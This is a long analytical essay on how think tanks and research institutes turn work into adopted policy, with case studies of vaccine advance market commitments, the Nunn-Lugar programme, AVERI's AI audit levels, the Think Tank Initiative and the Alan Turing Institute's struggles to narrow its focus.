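The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank that works on poverty, offers an older and fuller example. It asked why drug companies did so little research on diseases such as malaria. One reason is that poor countries can't pay much. The economist Michael Kremer had analysed a second reason around 2000. Once a company has spent its money on research, governments and aid agencies have every reason to push the price down to what a dose costs to make, and because companies expect this, they don't start the research.

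With money from the Gates Foundation, the think tank set up a working group in 2003 that included economists, lawyers and people who knew the vaccine industry. Its 2005 report, *Making Markets for Vaccines*, proposed an advance market commitment, in which donors sign a binding contract to pay a good price for a vaccine that nobody has yet made, and pay nothing if no vaccine works. The report included draft contract terms. In its main example, donors would guarantee $15 for each of the first 200 million courses of a malaria vaccine, a market worth $3 billion, and the company would have to sell further courses cheaply in return.

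Suppose research costs $1.5 billion and each course costs $1 to make. If buyers will pay only $1, the company can never recover its research costs. With the guarantee, it earns $14 on each of 200 million courses, or $2.8 billion. Ignoring the years of waiting, the research is worth doing if the chance of success is above about 54%.

In 2007, Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for a pilot. They chose a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and was killing more than 700,000 young children a year. The contracts capped the long-run price at $3.50 a dose, and the donors' fund added $3.50 for each early dose. In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each agreed to supply 30 million doses a year for ten years. That was 15% of the target of 200 million a year, so each company could draw 15% of the fund, or $225 million, enough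 to pay the extra $3.50 on its first 64 million doses. A company that sold all 300 million doses at the maximum price would receive an average of $4.25 a dose.

Ten years after the pilot opened, Kremer and two other economists, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, reported that three vaccines had been developed, over 150 million children immunised and an estimated 700,000 lives saved. They also found that the pneumococcal vaccine had spread through poor countries faster than the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment behind it. Kremer was judging his own idea, and the estimate covers all the lives saved by vaccination, but the commitment deserves credit only for those saved because the vaccine arrived sooner or in larger quantities than it otherwise would have.

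People still dispute how large that share is. Both companies' vaccines were already in late trials when donors made their promise, so the pilot could hardly test whether a commitment gets companies to begin research. Médecins Sans Frontières objected that the subsidy went to two rich companies for products they would have sold anyway, and that the price was too high. Defenders answer that there were too few factories, and that the companies needed a reason to build them for poor countries. The third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, came a decade later at about $2 a dose. That suggests the price cap was generous, though nobody else could supply the vaccine at that price in 2010.

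### Soviet weapons in a dissolving state

The Soviet Union had roughly 30,000 nuclear weapons when it began to break up in the second half of 1991. That November, four Harvard researchers, Kurt Campbell, Ashton Carter, Steven Miller and Charles Zraket, published *Soviet Nuclear Fission*. They warned that newly independent republics might keep the weapons on their soil, that warheads could be stolen or sold, and that the chain of command might break down. They wanted the United States to help secure and dismantle the arsenal.

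On 19 November, Carter briefed Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Richard Lugar, a senior Republican. Two days later the senators brought colleagues from both parties to a breakfast where Carter presented the findings again. The Senate passed their amendment within the week, by 86 votes to 8, and in December President Bush signed a law that let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on the work.

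By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had no nuclear weapons left. Money from the Nunn-Lugar programme was only part of the reason, since Ukraine also wanted security assurances and compensation for its uranium. The programme went on to help deactivate more than 7,600 warheads.

Nunn had gone to Moscow just after the failed coup in August and come back worried about the weapons, so the study didn't give him the idea. Earlier in November, he and his counterpart in the House, Les Aspin, had proposed $1 billion for the Soviet Union, but they withdrew the plan because colleagues didn't want to vote for foreign aid while Americans were worried about their own economy. The second proposal was for less than half as much, concentrated on weapons, had a Republican co-sponsor and came with the Harvard findings. Any of these changes might have been decisive. Carter joined the Pentagon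 in 1993 and oversaw the programme himself.

### The Launch Sequence

In 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank concerned with science and innovation, published *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of plans for using AI to speed up science and protect against AI's dangers. The plans are written so that a government or donor could fund them. One of them, "The Great Refactor", would spend $100 million on having AI tools rewrite 100 million lines of widely used code by 2030. The new code would be in Rust, a programming language that prevents a common type of security flaw. The plan addresses a specific harm and has a possible funder, a measurable target and a deadline.

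It is harder to show that anyone has adopted the plans. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, an AI platform for science that is meant to use robotic laboratories. *The Launch Sequence* had also called for such laboratories, but the department's scientists had already been building them for years. Work similar to the code-rewriting plan was also under way, because the Pentagon's research agency DARPA began a programme in 2024 to translate old code into Rust automatically. Firm evidence would be an agency or donor funding one of the plans by name.

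### An institute with one subject

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to work only on the auditing of the most advanced AI models. AVERI tries to work out what a good audit would involve and to get companies, insurers and governments to expect one, but it doesn't carry out audits itself.

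Its first major paper, written with researchers from many other organisations, defines four "assurance levels". The lowest resembles the best outside testing that companies already allow, which is short and depends heavily on what the company chooses to disclose. The highest would be reliable enough for rival countries to base a treaty on. The paper recommends the lower two levels for the near term and treats the upper two as needing more research. With a scale like this, a legislator can write a bill that requires a particular level without describing every test.

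The House audit bill and the September letter to the Senate show demand for audits, but they aren't evidence that AVERI created it. A better test will come if Congress requires audits and an agency has to define them. AVERI will have succeeded if the agency uses AVERI's levels in its definition. The definition should be in writing, so this can be checked.

AVERI has an unusually narrow focus, but it is on a remedy, auditing, rather than a problem. If it found that companies could easily fool auditors, or that audits gave the public false confidence, it might have to conclude that auditing wasn't worth pursuing. Few institutes would publish that about their own work. AVERI could partly guard against this by inviting critics of auditing to test its methods and publishing what they find.

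### Remembered because they worked

Think tanks like to cite the proposals on vaccine contracts and Soviet warheads because those proposals turned out well. They rarely mention carefully drafted bills that a committee ignored. To judge whether specific proposals succeed more often than vague ones, we would need to know how many of each succeeded and how many failed.

Governments could adopt specific proposals much more often than vague ones and still adopt few of them. If they adopted one in 50 specific proposals and one in 500 vague ones, a specific proposal would be ten times as likely to succeed, but a think tank that wrote ten of them would still have an 82% chance of seeing none adopted. The White House's AI Action Plan gives a sense of the real odds. It contains about 90 recommended actions, and the White House received 10,068 comments while preparing it.

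Green-Lowe's list of eleven policies is better evidence than either famous case because he wrote it before anyone knew which would succeed. About a year and a half later, one policy was close to becoming law and another had been introduced in Congress. That is a respectable result, but the list is short, and a hearing about smuggling gave the policy closest to passing its final push.

Powerful sponsors could also explain why the older proposals succeeded. Nunn chaired the committee that oversaw the Pentagon's budget. The British and Italian finance ministers supported the vaccine plan, as did a foundation that had paid for the working group. Drafting may matter most once a proposal has a sponsor, who may have little time to act. Nunn had only a few weeks before Congress went home. Funders could test how much sponsors matter by keeping a public list of every proposal they pay for, noting whether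 it had a sponsor when it was written and what had become of it five years later.

### Research with nothing to adopt yet

A strict rule that every project must end in a text that could be adopted would discourage work on problems that nobody knows how to solve. For example, nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system much more capable than its overseers is deceiving them, so there is no bill to write about it. A researcher who needed a proposal by the end of the year would put that question off and choose something easier, such as a reporting requirement.

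Both older successes drew on research that would have failed the rule. Kremer's early papers on vaccine markets were economic theory, and a working group later turned them into contract terms. Carter and Zraket edited *Managing Nuclear Operations*, a long scholarly book published in 1987 about how nuclear forces are commanded and what might make them fail. It did not propose an amendment, and few people then expected the Soviet Union to break up. Without that kind of knowledge, Carter would have had much less to tell the senators in 1991.

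## What unrestricted funding did for think tanks in 20 countries

Scholarly work with no immediate product, like Carter and Zraket's book on nuclear command, needs a funder willing to wait. Core funding can pay for such work. Supporters of core funding also claim it lets a think tank choose its own priorities and stick to them, because staff no longer have to study whatever the next client wants.

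The Think Tank Initiative acted on this claim on a large scale. Between 2008 and 2019 it had well over 200 million Canadian dollars to spend on think tanks in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Two outside evaluations give good reason to believe the money gave these think tanks more say over what they studied. There is much less evidence that they chose better-defined problems, or that they could keep their priorities once the money ran out.

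### 607 applicants

The Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, developed the idea in 2006 and 2007. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), which funds research in poorer countries, ran the programme, and the Gates Foundation and the British, Dutch and Norwegian governments also contributed. The first call, in 2008, drew 284 applications from 11 African countries, and IDRC chose 24 think tanks. A second call, covering 12 countries in Latin America and South Asia, drew 323 applications, and IDRC chose 28 more.

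Programme staff drew up a shortlist based on research quality, independence and organisational capacity. Shortlisted applicants then assessed themselves, and a staff member and an outside expert visited each one. According to the *Final Report of the External Evaluation of the Think Tank Initiative* (Young, Hauck and Engel, 2013), some think tanks with a strong record in advocacy seemed to meet all the criteria but received no funding. Green-Lowe makes much the same complaint about AI safety donors.

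Sources disagree about how many think tanks the programme supported, partly because the number fell over time. It began with 52 and stopped three grants because of poor performance or governance problems, which left 49, although a statement from the programme in On Think Tanks' *The external evaluation of the Think Tank Initiative* (2013) gives 48. The remaining grantees had to reapply for a second phase, which ran from 2014 to 2019. For this phase, IDRC's *Think Tank Initiative* page gives 48 think tanks in 20 countries, but *External Evaluation of the Think Tank Initiative (TTI)* (Christoplos, Pain and colleagues, 2019) gives 43. The lower figure is more reliable because the evaluators interviewed the directors of all 43. IDRC's 48 may be the earlier total.

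### A quarter of the budget

Core grants ranged from 133,000 to 800,000 Canadian dollars a year. On average they covered about a quarter of a think tank's operating costs. Most covered between 20% and 30%, though the share was 8% for a large Nigerian institute and up to 80% for a small Tanzanian one. Young and colleagues thought a quarter was about right, since it gave think tanks some room to develop without making them depend on a single source. The think tanks planned to spend roughly half of the money on research and the rest on communications and improving how they were run.

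The programme also offered technical help. Regional officers advised directors, workshops covered subjects such as fundraising, and a separate fund helped pay for joint projects if the think tanks also contributed. Christoplos and colleagues concluded that the core grant did the most good, followed by the regular conversations with regional officers. Training had mixed results, and several directors couldn't remember whether they had sent anyone to it.

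The donors never fully agreed on what the money was for. Some thought a stronger think tank would find the right questions itself, while others wanted grantees to work on particular policy issues that the donors considered important. The programme had no explicit theory of change in its first phase. Taylor (2022), who managed the programme in its second phase, describes the result in *Evaluating Capacity-Strengthening Impact*: some funders would have counted the programme a success if think tanks improved policy in their countries, and others if the organisations themselves visibly changed.

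### From 57% to 76%

For the 2013 evaluation, Young and colleagues asked grantees for short accounts of the most significant change the programme had made to how they produced or used evidence. Thirty-one think tanks sent 65 of these "stories of change", including eight from one think tank, and another 18 sent none. The team then visited 17 grantees in eight countries and checked many of the stories with outsiders. About half described a change in policy. But asking for the most significant change encourages grantees to report good news, and many of the changes had begun before the programme did.

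The evaluation also used figures that grantees reported each year. Between 2009 and 2012, the average number of full-time research staff rose from 17 to 23. Total staff rose only from 31 to 35 because the think tanks cut administrative and technical posts. In West Africa, total staff fell by 8%.

Autonomy in defining research topics, the most relevant figure, rose from 57% to 76% over the same period. This seems to be the share of research projects whose topics the think tanks chose themselves. Young and colleagues say a rise was to be expected, since grantees spent part of the core grant on research projects of their own.

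The share of the rise this could explain depends on how many of a think tank's projects the core grant paid for. If the grant paid for a quarter of them, and the think tank chose all the topics for those projects and still chose 57% of the topics for the rest, it would have chosen 68% overall. The grant would have to pay for 44% of the projects to bring that figure to 76%.

So either core money paid for more of the research than its share of the budget suggests, or the think tanks also gained some freedom over work that other people paid for. The second possibility is more interesting, because it would mean that a modest core grant improves a think tank's position with all its funders. Christoplos and colleagues found some support for it in their interviews, where grantees said they could now turn down assignments that might damage their reputation, including "field hand" roles collecting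 data for foreign institutes. The 2013 figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the evaluators had some doubts about the accuracy of the database they came from.

### A return of 920,000%

The 2013 evaluation also includes an estimate by Redstone Strategy Group, a consultancy the Hewlett Foundation had hired to calculate the return on policies that think tanks had helped to shape. In one case, the Indian Institute of Dalit Studies, which works on discrimination against the castes once called untouchable, had spent 15 person-years, at a cost of about US$250,000, on shaping anti-discrimination rules for universities. Redstone estimated that the rules could raise the lifetime income of Dalit graduates by $2.3 billion.

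Young and colleagues give the ratio of benefits to costs as "$9,000:$1 or 9,000%". But $2.3 billion in benefits divided by $250,000 in costs is 9,200, and a ratio of 9,200 to 1 is 920,000%. The error makes the Indian result look closer to the other three in the evaluation, which are 1,500% for a case in Peru, 650% for one in Bolivia and 201% for one in Sri Lanka. If those three percentages are right, the Indian project did about 600 times as well as the Peruvian one, rather than the six times that 9,000% implies. Such a large gap is a good reason to doubt the Indian result.

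The evaluation then compares these ratios with World Bank norms of 20% to 100%. Those norms are presumably rates of return, which count only the gain. They can't be ratios of benefits to costs, because a project whose benefits were worth 20% of its costs would lose most of its money. As a rate of return, Sri Lanka's 201% would be 101%, which is about the top of the World Bank's range, not double it.

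Correcting the arithmetic doesn't make the estimate stronger. The rules dated from 2012, so by 2013 nobody could have observed their effect on lifetime incomes. The $2.3 billion is a forecast that depends on universities obeying the rules and graduates finding well-paid work. The calculation also compares the whole benefit with one institute's costs, although the consultants were studying policies to which think tanks could claim only "some contribution". If the institute deserved 1% of the credit and the rules achieved 1% of the predicted gain, the institute's share of the benefit would be $230,000, slightly less than the project's cost.

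Young and colleagues reply that even a fraction of the estimated returns would make the programme worthwhile. That is true, but nobody knows what that fraction is. The estimates also come from four policies that think tanks had influenced, so they leave out projects that had no influence.

### What the think tanks did with their freedom

A think tank gains autonomy when it chooses more of its own topics, but those topics need not address the same problem. One that used to choose 11 of its 20 topics and now chooses 15 has gained autonomy, whether all 15 are about malaria or each is about something different.

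Some grantees seem to have used their freedom to research a wider range of topics. In a follow-up survey for the 2013 evaluation, 88% of respondents saw strong evidence of greater breadth and depth in the research, which they meant as praise. Staff at the Institute of Governance Studies in Bangladesh divided its history since 2005 into five "eras", including one in 2010 and 2011 when it diversified its research, just as the core funding began to arrive.

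The Makerere Institute of Social Research in Uganda changed even more. It used core funding to rethink its work and built a doctoral programme around broad themes. It had mostly produced what it now calls "how-to guides" before the grant, but came to see its job as "theory making". One of its studies examined the return of land in Burundi, starting from the period before colonial rule. An independent commission thought the institute had improved the standard of its research to an extraordinary degree. Christoplos and colleagues also admired the institute, but conceded that such work is somewhat removed from most policymakers' concerns. On Green-Lowe's scale, the institute used its core funding to move further from any decision.

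The Ethiopian Development Research Institute used similar freedom differently, sending promising junior staff abroad for degrees and giving them considerable choice of projects when they came back. They said this was why they stayed despite low pay. In one project, researchers studied why ambitious industrial policies were failing to reach the frontline officials who had to carry them out, whose salaries and motivation had declined. This was a specific institutional failure that the government could act on. Officials agreed that the research was relevant but doubted that they could change the underlying structures.

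The same kind of funding therefore supported research with and without a problem focus. The aims of the people in charge probably made the difference. The Indian Institute of Dalit Studies, for example, had a clear subject before the programme began.

One interviewee told Christoplos and colleagues about the danger of becoming a "research hotel", where researchers and donors place their projects but nobody sets a direction. The evaluators blame this mainly on short-term project funding, which makes researchers chase whatever contract comes next. But letting all researchers follow their own interests could leave an organisation without a direction just as quickly. The programme reduced the risk by paying for research directors and coordinators. A director with core funding can turn down a good project that doesn't fit the organisation's direction, though the grant doesn't require this.

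The programme was well placed to study whether think tanks keep the priorities they choose. Grantees who reapplied in 2014 had to state their goals for the next five years. Somebody could compare those goals with the projects each think tank was running in 2018, but the evaluation's main findings don't include such a comparison.

### Two direct successes in 19

Christoplos and colleagues followed the second phase for more than three years, studying 13 think tanks closely and interviewing the directors of the others. Of the 40 they could classify, half had grown rapidly or become very different organisations, and a third had consolidated their position. The rest had merely survived, some in hostile political conditions.

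There is less evidence on policy influence. The evaluators examined 19 case studies of research and communications and found direct influence on a policy in only two. In five they saw no influence yet, though some might come later. In the others, the work had mostly contributed to a debate, raised awareness or supplied evidence to campaigners.

The evaluators judged the programme mainly on "positioning", which includes a think tank's credibility, contacts and skill at communicating. They argue that direct successes are the wrong measure, because a core grant can put a think tank in a good position to be heard, but politics decides whether anyone listens. Their approach is fair to think tanks in countries whose governments ignore evidence. It also makes failure hard to detect, because a think tank can be well positioned for years without influencing anything.

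The one independent check came from surveys, paid for by the programme, in which officials and other people involved in policy rated the think tanks' work. For the 13 think tanks they studied closely, Christoplos and colleagues found no overall match between these ratings and their own judgements of what had changed. They suggest that respondents were remembering older work or valued different things. Both explanations are possible, but Christoplos and colleagues might also have been too generous, because they relied heavily on what the think tanks said about themselves.

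The clearest success came from El Salvador. In February 2016 the government introduced a pension reform and wanted parliament to pass it within 60 days. FUSADES, a think tank with roots in the business world, joined a broad coalition against the bill. It produced videos and almost daily social media posts, using communications skills it had built with the programme's support. In September 2017, parliament unanimously passed a version that met the coalition's main criticisms. A project grant tied to a 2014 work plan would probably not have paid for this campaign. FUSADES might also have stayed out of the campaign if it had stuck rigidly to its 2014 priorities.

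### When the grants stopped

Grantees knew from the start that support would last ten years at most. The donors hoped other funders would adopt the same approach, but by the late 2010s many were moving towards short projects and large international consultancies instead.

Most grantees ended the programme somewhat more stable than they began it, but only a few had made major progress in raising money. Some were already going back to consultancy work and had fewer permanent senior staff, and at least two no longer employed any national staff with a doctorate. One grantee said that "our suit became too large". IDRC's own ratings of financial and organisational risk improved for four of the 43 think tanks over the decade, worsened for four and stayed the same for 35. Christoplos and colleagues point out that staying the same was an achievement for organisations that had grown while other funding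 became scarcer.

The think tanks that coped best tended to have savings. The Institute of Policy Studies in Sri Lanka already had an endowment, and because the core grant covered its needs for a decade, it could let the endowment grow until it was large enough to pay all core operating costs. Most others had no such fund, and IDRC did not let them use the grant to start one. So the programme helped think tanks choose their own subjects while it lasted, but left many of them without the money to continue doing so.

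### The 555 that were turned down

Neither evaluation compared the grantees with similar think tanks that had no core grant. The programme picked promising organisations, and some of them would have hired more researchers anyway. Demand for evidence was also rising in several of the countries for reasons unrelated to the programme.

Taylor says that the funders discussed a comparison at length but thought it unrealistic to study applicants who had been turned down. IDRC already knew a lot about some of the 555 rejected think tanks, which had got as far as a visit and a full assessment, and the 2013 team managed to interview a few. A rejected think tank has little reason to fill in questionnaires for five years, but a small yearly payment to twenty of the runners-up, in return for figures on their staff and research topics, would have cost very little compared with the grants.

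The closest thing to a comparison of a think tank with and without support comes from one grantee, the African Institute for Applied Economics in Nigeria. An earlier IDRC-funded programme supported it until 2003. When that support ended, the institute published less and did less outreach. Its outreach picked up again once the Think Tank Initiative began funding it. This pattern is harder to attribute to the institute's own promise, but it is only one case, and both programmes offered more than money.

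The lack of a comparison also makes it hard to tell from the evaluations whether core funding works better than project funding. Christoplos and colleagues write that no verifiable evidence suggests a different model would have worked as well. But they acknowledge that they studied only this model, so they also have no evidence that another would have worked worse. They cite a Swedish-funded evaluation of core support in Ukraine that reported similar benefits. The case for core funding therefore rests mostly on the accounts of its recipients, who know best what it let them do but also have an interest in getting more.

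### AI safety think tanks start from somewhere else

Many of the programme's grantees had depended on commissions from aid agencies and foreign institutes, so a core grant gave them more freedom to choose their own research topics. AI safety think tanks seldom depend on clients and can already ask Coefficient Giving for general support. A think tank that already chooses nearly all its topics would gain little autonomy from more unrestricted money. If its research lacks a clear problem, the money might just pay for work on more subjects.

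Two features of the programme could still be useful to AI safety think tanks. The first is its length. Christoplos and colleagues concluded that ten years was about right for a think tank to transform itself, though established ones may need less. Coefficient's grants are usually far shorter, and a researcher who doesn't know whether their job will exist in 18 months has good reason to avoid a problem that will take five years.

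The size of the grant relative to the budget also matters. A think tank that gets a quarter of its income from one donor can risk annoying that donor. In a field where one funder supplies most of the money, a think tank may get 80% of its income from a single grant, and its director will probably still think about what the funder would like to read, even though the grant is unrestricted. Several smaller core grants from different donors would be closer to what the Think Tank Initiative tried.

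In return for a five-year core grant, funders could also ask a think tank to publish its priorities at the start and explain each year what it had added, dropped or finished. The think tank would still choose its own subjects.

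## The Alan Turing Institute and attempts to impose a focus

A public funder and then a government minister tried to choose research topics for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The institute had about 101 projects in 2025, even though reviewers and its own managers had already been trying to narrow its work. Much of the argument took place in published reviews and leaked letters, so the institute is a well-documented case of what an imposed focus can achieve.

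The Alan Turing Institute is a research institute with a policy role, not an AI safety think tank. Most of its work applies AI to other subjects, such as jet engines, sea ice and hospital patients. In *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026), George Williamson, who became its chief executive in 2026, told the Guardian that he had seen no convincing evidence for the odds some people in the industry give of AI wiping out humanity. But the institute also advises government. A dozen departments have used its guidance on AI ethics, and it runs a centre that brings officials and researchers together on security technology.

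### How the work spread

The government announced the institute in the 2014 budget, with £42 million over five years for data science. *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025), an essay based on interviews with insiders, academics and civil servants, argues that its goals were vague from the start. In 2017 the government added AI to the remit. By 2023 the institute had three goals: to do world-class research and apply it to national and global challenges, to train people, and to inform public debate. Almost any project that used data could serve one of these, so managers had little reason to turn one down.

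The institute's decision-making also made it hard to end existing work. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), its main public funder, found in its *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) that the founding agreement involved the board in operational decisions and gave every board member a veto. The founding universities, each with its own researchers and interests, kept their influence after they stopped contributing core funding.

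A veto makes it hard to close existing projects. If closing a project needed the consent of five universities, and each had a one in five chance of objecting, the closure would go ahead only about a third of the time. Starting a project is easier with outside funding, because nobody on the board has to give anything up.

Much of the institute's money came from companies, charities and government departments, which funded particular projects. The Lloyd's Register Foundation gave £10 million for engineering research. Partners included the security agencies GCHQ and MI5, the bank HSBC and the drug company Roche. EPSRC's core grant of £15 million a year paid for rent, administration and some research. For a couple of years EPSRC renewed this grant only one year at a time, which made it risky for the institute to start a long programme.

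Over five years the institute worked on several hundred projects. One built an AI system that controlled a section of airspace in live trials, another predicted Arctic sea ice six months ahead, and a third brought AI researchers together with humanities scholars. Some of this work was excellent, but the projects had little in common.

### The 2024 review

The institute had tried to narrow its work before the reviewers reported. Its 2023 strategy, "Turing 2.0", organised research around three "grand challenges": defence and national security, the environment and sustainability, and healthcare. EPSRC's review panel, which worked from May to December 2023, liked the tighter focus. The panel supported all three challenges, although two of its seven members worked for the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory.

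The panel couldn't tell from the strategy which existing activities would end, or what results the institute expected. The chief executive and the chair convinced the panel of their commitment, but the panel doubted that staff understood the strategy as clearly as they did. Some academics told the panel that a single university could have done the institute's research, but others disagreed.

The review made further core funding conditional on a new governance structure, a clearer strategy, a plan for carrying it out, and a five-year financial plan. The plan for carrying out the strategy had to list what the institute would discontinue. This is a good test of a strategy, because an organisation can add a heading such as "healthcare" without upsetting anyone, but it has to explain what each project is for when it decides which ones to close.

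The panel was less decisive about the institute's policy role. Some departments trusted the institute's advice, while others found it too slow. The panel asked funders and government to decide whether advising departments was one of the institute's main jobs, since that would require different staff who could respond quickly.

The government announced £100 million for the institute in the March 2024 budget, before the review came out in April. Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute 'not yet satisfactory'* describes this as a five-year package, which would be £20 million a year, a third more than the minimum the panel recommended. But Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance 'not fit for purpose'* (2024) notes that Tony Blair and William Hague, former leaders of the two main parties, had recommended winding the institute down.

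### Cuts, and then a letter

Narrowing the institute's work was difficult. In December 2024 more than 90 employees signed a letter saying they had no confidence in its leadership. The institute later closed or transferred almost a quarter of its 101 projects. AcademicJobs' *Alan Turing Institute underperformance review significant changes ordered* says the changes affected up to 140 staff. The closures and transfers left more than 75 projects but didn't give them a common purpose.

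In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the institute's chair calling for new leadership and for the institute to prioritise defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities", meaning a country's ability to control its own AI. The letter implied less emphasis on health and the environment, as Milmo (2025) reported in *Minister demands defence-led overhaul of leading AI institute*.

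Kyle had little formal power to impose a focus. UnHerd (2025) pointed out on 14 August that ministers don't choose the institute's chief executive or set its strategy, and can't interfere in the research council's funding decisions. But the institute depended heavily on public money, so its legal independence gave it limited protection. Employees had alleged that Kyle threatened to withdraw its funding, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025). On 15 August, the institute agreed to "step up" its defence work.

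Whistleblowers had complained to the Charity Commission, accusing the institute's leaders of misusing public funds and failing to fulfil its mission. Jean Innes, chief executive since 2023, announced her resignation on 4 September 2025. Kyle lost the technology job in a reshuffle the same month. AcademicJobs reports that the commission closed its case in March 2026 after giving the institute formal advice, and that the chair, Doug Gurr, resigned on 1 April.

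Later in April, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which EPSRC is part of, published a second review. The *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* found scientific excellence, but concluded that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". It recommended a "single purpose mission" with national resilience, security and defence at its core. It also said the institute should bring back external scientific advice and set priorities more openly. UKRI gave the institute until September 2026 to produce a plan with "critical success factors", which an independent reviewer would then assess.

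On 30 November 2026, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* reported that academic reviewers had found "positive progress" and thought the institute was on the right trajectory.

### Six versions of the focus

Williamson used to run the government unit that builds gadgets for British spy agencies, so one might expect the institute to have settled on defence. But descriptions of its focus have kept changing:

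| Date | Source of the description | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | The institute's strategy | Defence and national security; environment and sustainability; healthcare |
| July 2025 | Peter Kyle's letter | Defence, national security and sovereign capabilities |
| October 2025 | The institute's new research programme | Defence, national security, health and the environment |
| April 2026 | UKRI's review | One mission, with national resilience, security and defence at its core |
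| October 2026 | Williamson's interview | National resilience, from protecting critical systems to spotting state-backed disinformation |
| October 2026 | A job advert | Environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental AI research |

The October 2025 programme kept all three of the old subjects (Claridge, 2025, *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*), even though the institute had promised Kyle more defence work two months earlier. Six months after UKRI recommended a single mission, applicants for a senior post would still have read in the job advert (The Alan Turing Institute, *Vacancy Search Results*) that the institute had several, although the advert may just reuse old wording.

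"National resilience" is also broader than defence. It could cover floods, epidemics, power cuts and election interference, so an institute could adopt it as its only mission and still keep most of its old projects.

### Whose fault it was

Critiques such as *How not to build an AI Institute* and UnHerd's largely blame the institute itself. They argue that it lacked a clear purpose and that the universities behind it had little reason to give it one. Academics advance by publishing in their own field, and universities gain from grants that support their own staff, so neither gains much from a national institute that drops their subject to concentrate on another. EPSRC's review supports part of this argument. It found that the vetoes slowed decisions and that some universities saw the institute as a competitor for grants.

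Although EPSRC commissioned that review and had a seat on the institute's board, the panel also criticised EPSRC's one-year grants, and warned UKRI not to set up another institute in the same way without understanding the consequences. EPSRC was therefore partly responsible for the lack of focus it complained about.

Staff have put more of the blame on managers. After Innes resigned, one employee told Times Higher Education that her departure alone wouldn't fix the institute, because some executives and board members had been there for years before she arrived. *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (Times Higher Education, 2025) describes a staff meeting at which leaders reportedly said that health and environment work might continue with money from outside government, and then that the institute needed to focus on the government's priorities. The account of the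 meeting is second-hand, and employees who might lose their jobs have an interest in attacking the people making the cuts. But their letter of no confidence can't have been a protest against Kyle's demand for defence work, because it came seven months before his letter.

A third group objects to the government's interference. Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who helps lead a parliamentary group on AI, accepted that defence was a reasonable subject but thought ministers were using it as "cover for broader institutional failure". He wanted the institute to give dispassionate advice on regulation. Lib Dem Voice's *The UK Government must rethink its AI R&D* argues that the government should have created a separate defence institute and left the Turing to its civilian work.

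The government replied that an organisation so reliant on public money should expect the government to have some say in its future. That argument is reasonable for the institute's research on aircraft or hospitals, but less so for its policy advice. Leaders allegedly told the same staff meeting that ministers weren't interested in digital society and policy. If an adviser drops subjects because ministers aren't interested in them, they will hear less about what they have overlooked.

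The vague goals and the founding agreement are about a decade older than Kyle's letter, so his intervention can't have caused the original lack of focus. Innes didn't cause it either, though she and her colleagues were responsible for how they made the cuts. Government pressure better explains why the institute picked defence and why its independence now looks weaker. The three groups are mostly explaining different parts of what happened, and could all be partly right.

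### Fewer topics or a chosen problem

An organisation can cut its list of topics without choosing a problem. The institute's 2023 strategy defined its defence challenge as protecting the UK, its people and the places they live. Dropping health and the environment would not have made its defence work any better defined. Kyle gave the institute a subject rather than the kind of question that a client brings to RAND.

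Cutting projects by subject can even remove work that addresses a clear problem. One of the institute's projects, SPARRA, predicts which patients are at risk of going back into hospital. It concerns a specific harm, doctors can act on its predictions, and the health service can count readmissions. It meets at least the first three parts of the test for problem focus, but it has no obvious place in an institute for defence, even though a vague project on "emerging threats" would fit there.

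The institute's leaders promised Kyle that they would concentrate on work that companies and individual universities can't or won't do. This is a sensible way to avoid duplication, and EPSRC's panel had asked for something similar, but it doesn't help the institute decide which of those projects are worth doing.

The most promising part of the new programme is narrower than any of the six descriptions. Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025) reports a plan to build AI tools that protect energy, transport and utilities from cyberattacks. In 2026 the Alan Turing Institute was hiring a researcher for such a programme, which also covers the old equipment many of these services still use. The harm is clear, and the companies that run power stations and railways can act on it. To meet the rest of the test, the institute could set an acceptable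 recovery time in advance, run simulated attacks on a few real control systems each year, and measure how long each takes to recover.

Starting with a problem like this also gives researchers a reason for each cut. They can close a project because it doesn't help to keep the power on, and its staff can dispute that. If a project closes because its subject has gone out of favour, its staff can only argue that the subject should come back into favour.

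Governments change which subjects they favour. The £100 million that a Conservative government announced in March 2024 was for health and the environment as well as defence. Sixteen months later, a Labour minister wanted defence to come first. A five-year health project started because of the budget announcement would by then have been less than a third of the way through.

So far, though, the emphasis on security has outlasted the minister who demanded it. Liz Kendall succeeded Kyle, and UKRI backed a similar mission while she was in office. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the science department, which also housed the AI Security Institute, and split its work among three others, according to a parliamentary committee's notice for its session on *Machinery of government changes* (UK Parliament, 2026). Kendall left the government, and Jonathan Reynolds became the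 third minister in a year to hold the science brief. Security was still central to Williamson's plans when he was interviewed three months later. A focus can survive a change of minister if officials, funders and the institute's own head also want it.

The progress that reviewers found at the institute in November 2026 doesn't prove that narrowing its focus worked, because it changed its constitution, chief executive, chair, projects and priorities within about two and a half years, and nobody can separate the effects. There is also no similar institute that kept a broad remit to compare it with. AI safety think tanks differ from the institute, since most are smaller, depend on private donors and don't have founding universities with vetoes. The institute's history is useful mainly as a counterexample to the idea that an organisation will find its purpose if somebody makes it drop enough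 subjects.

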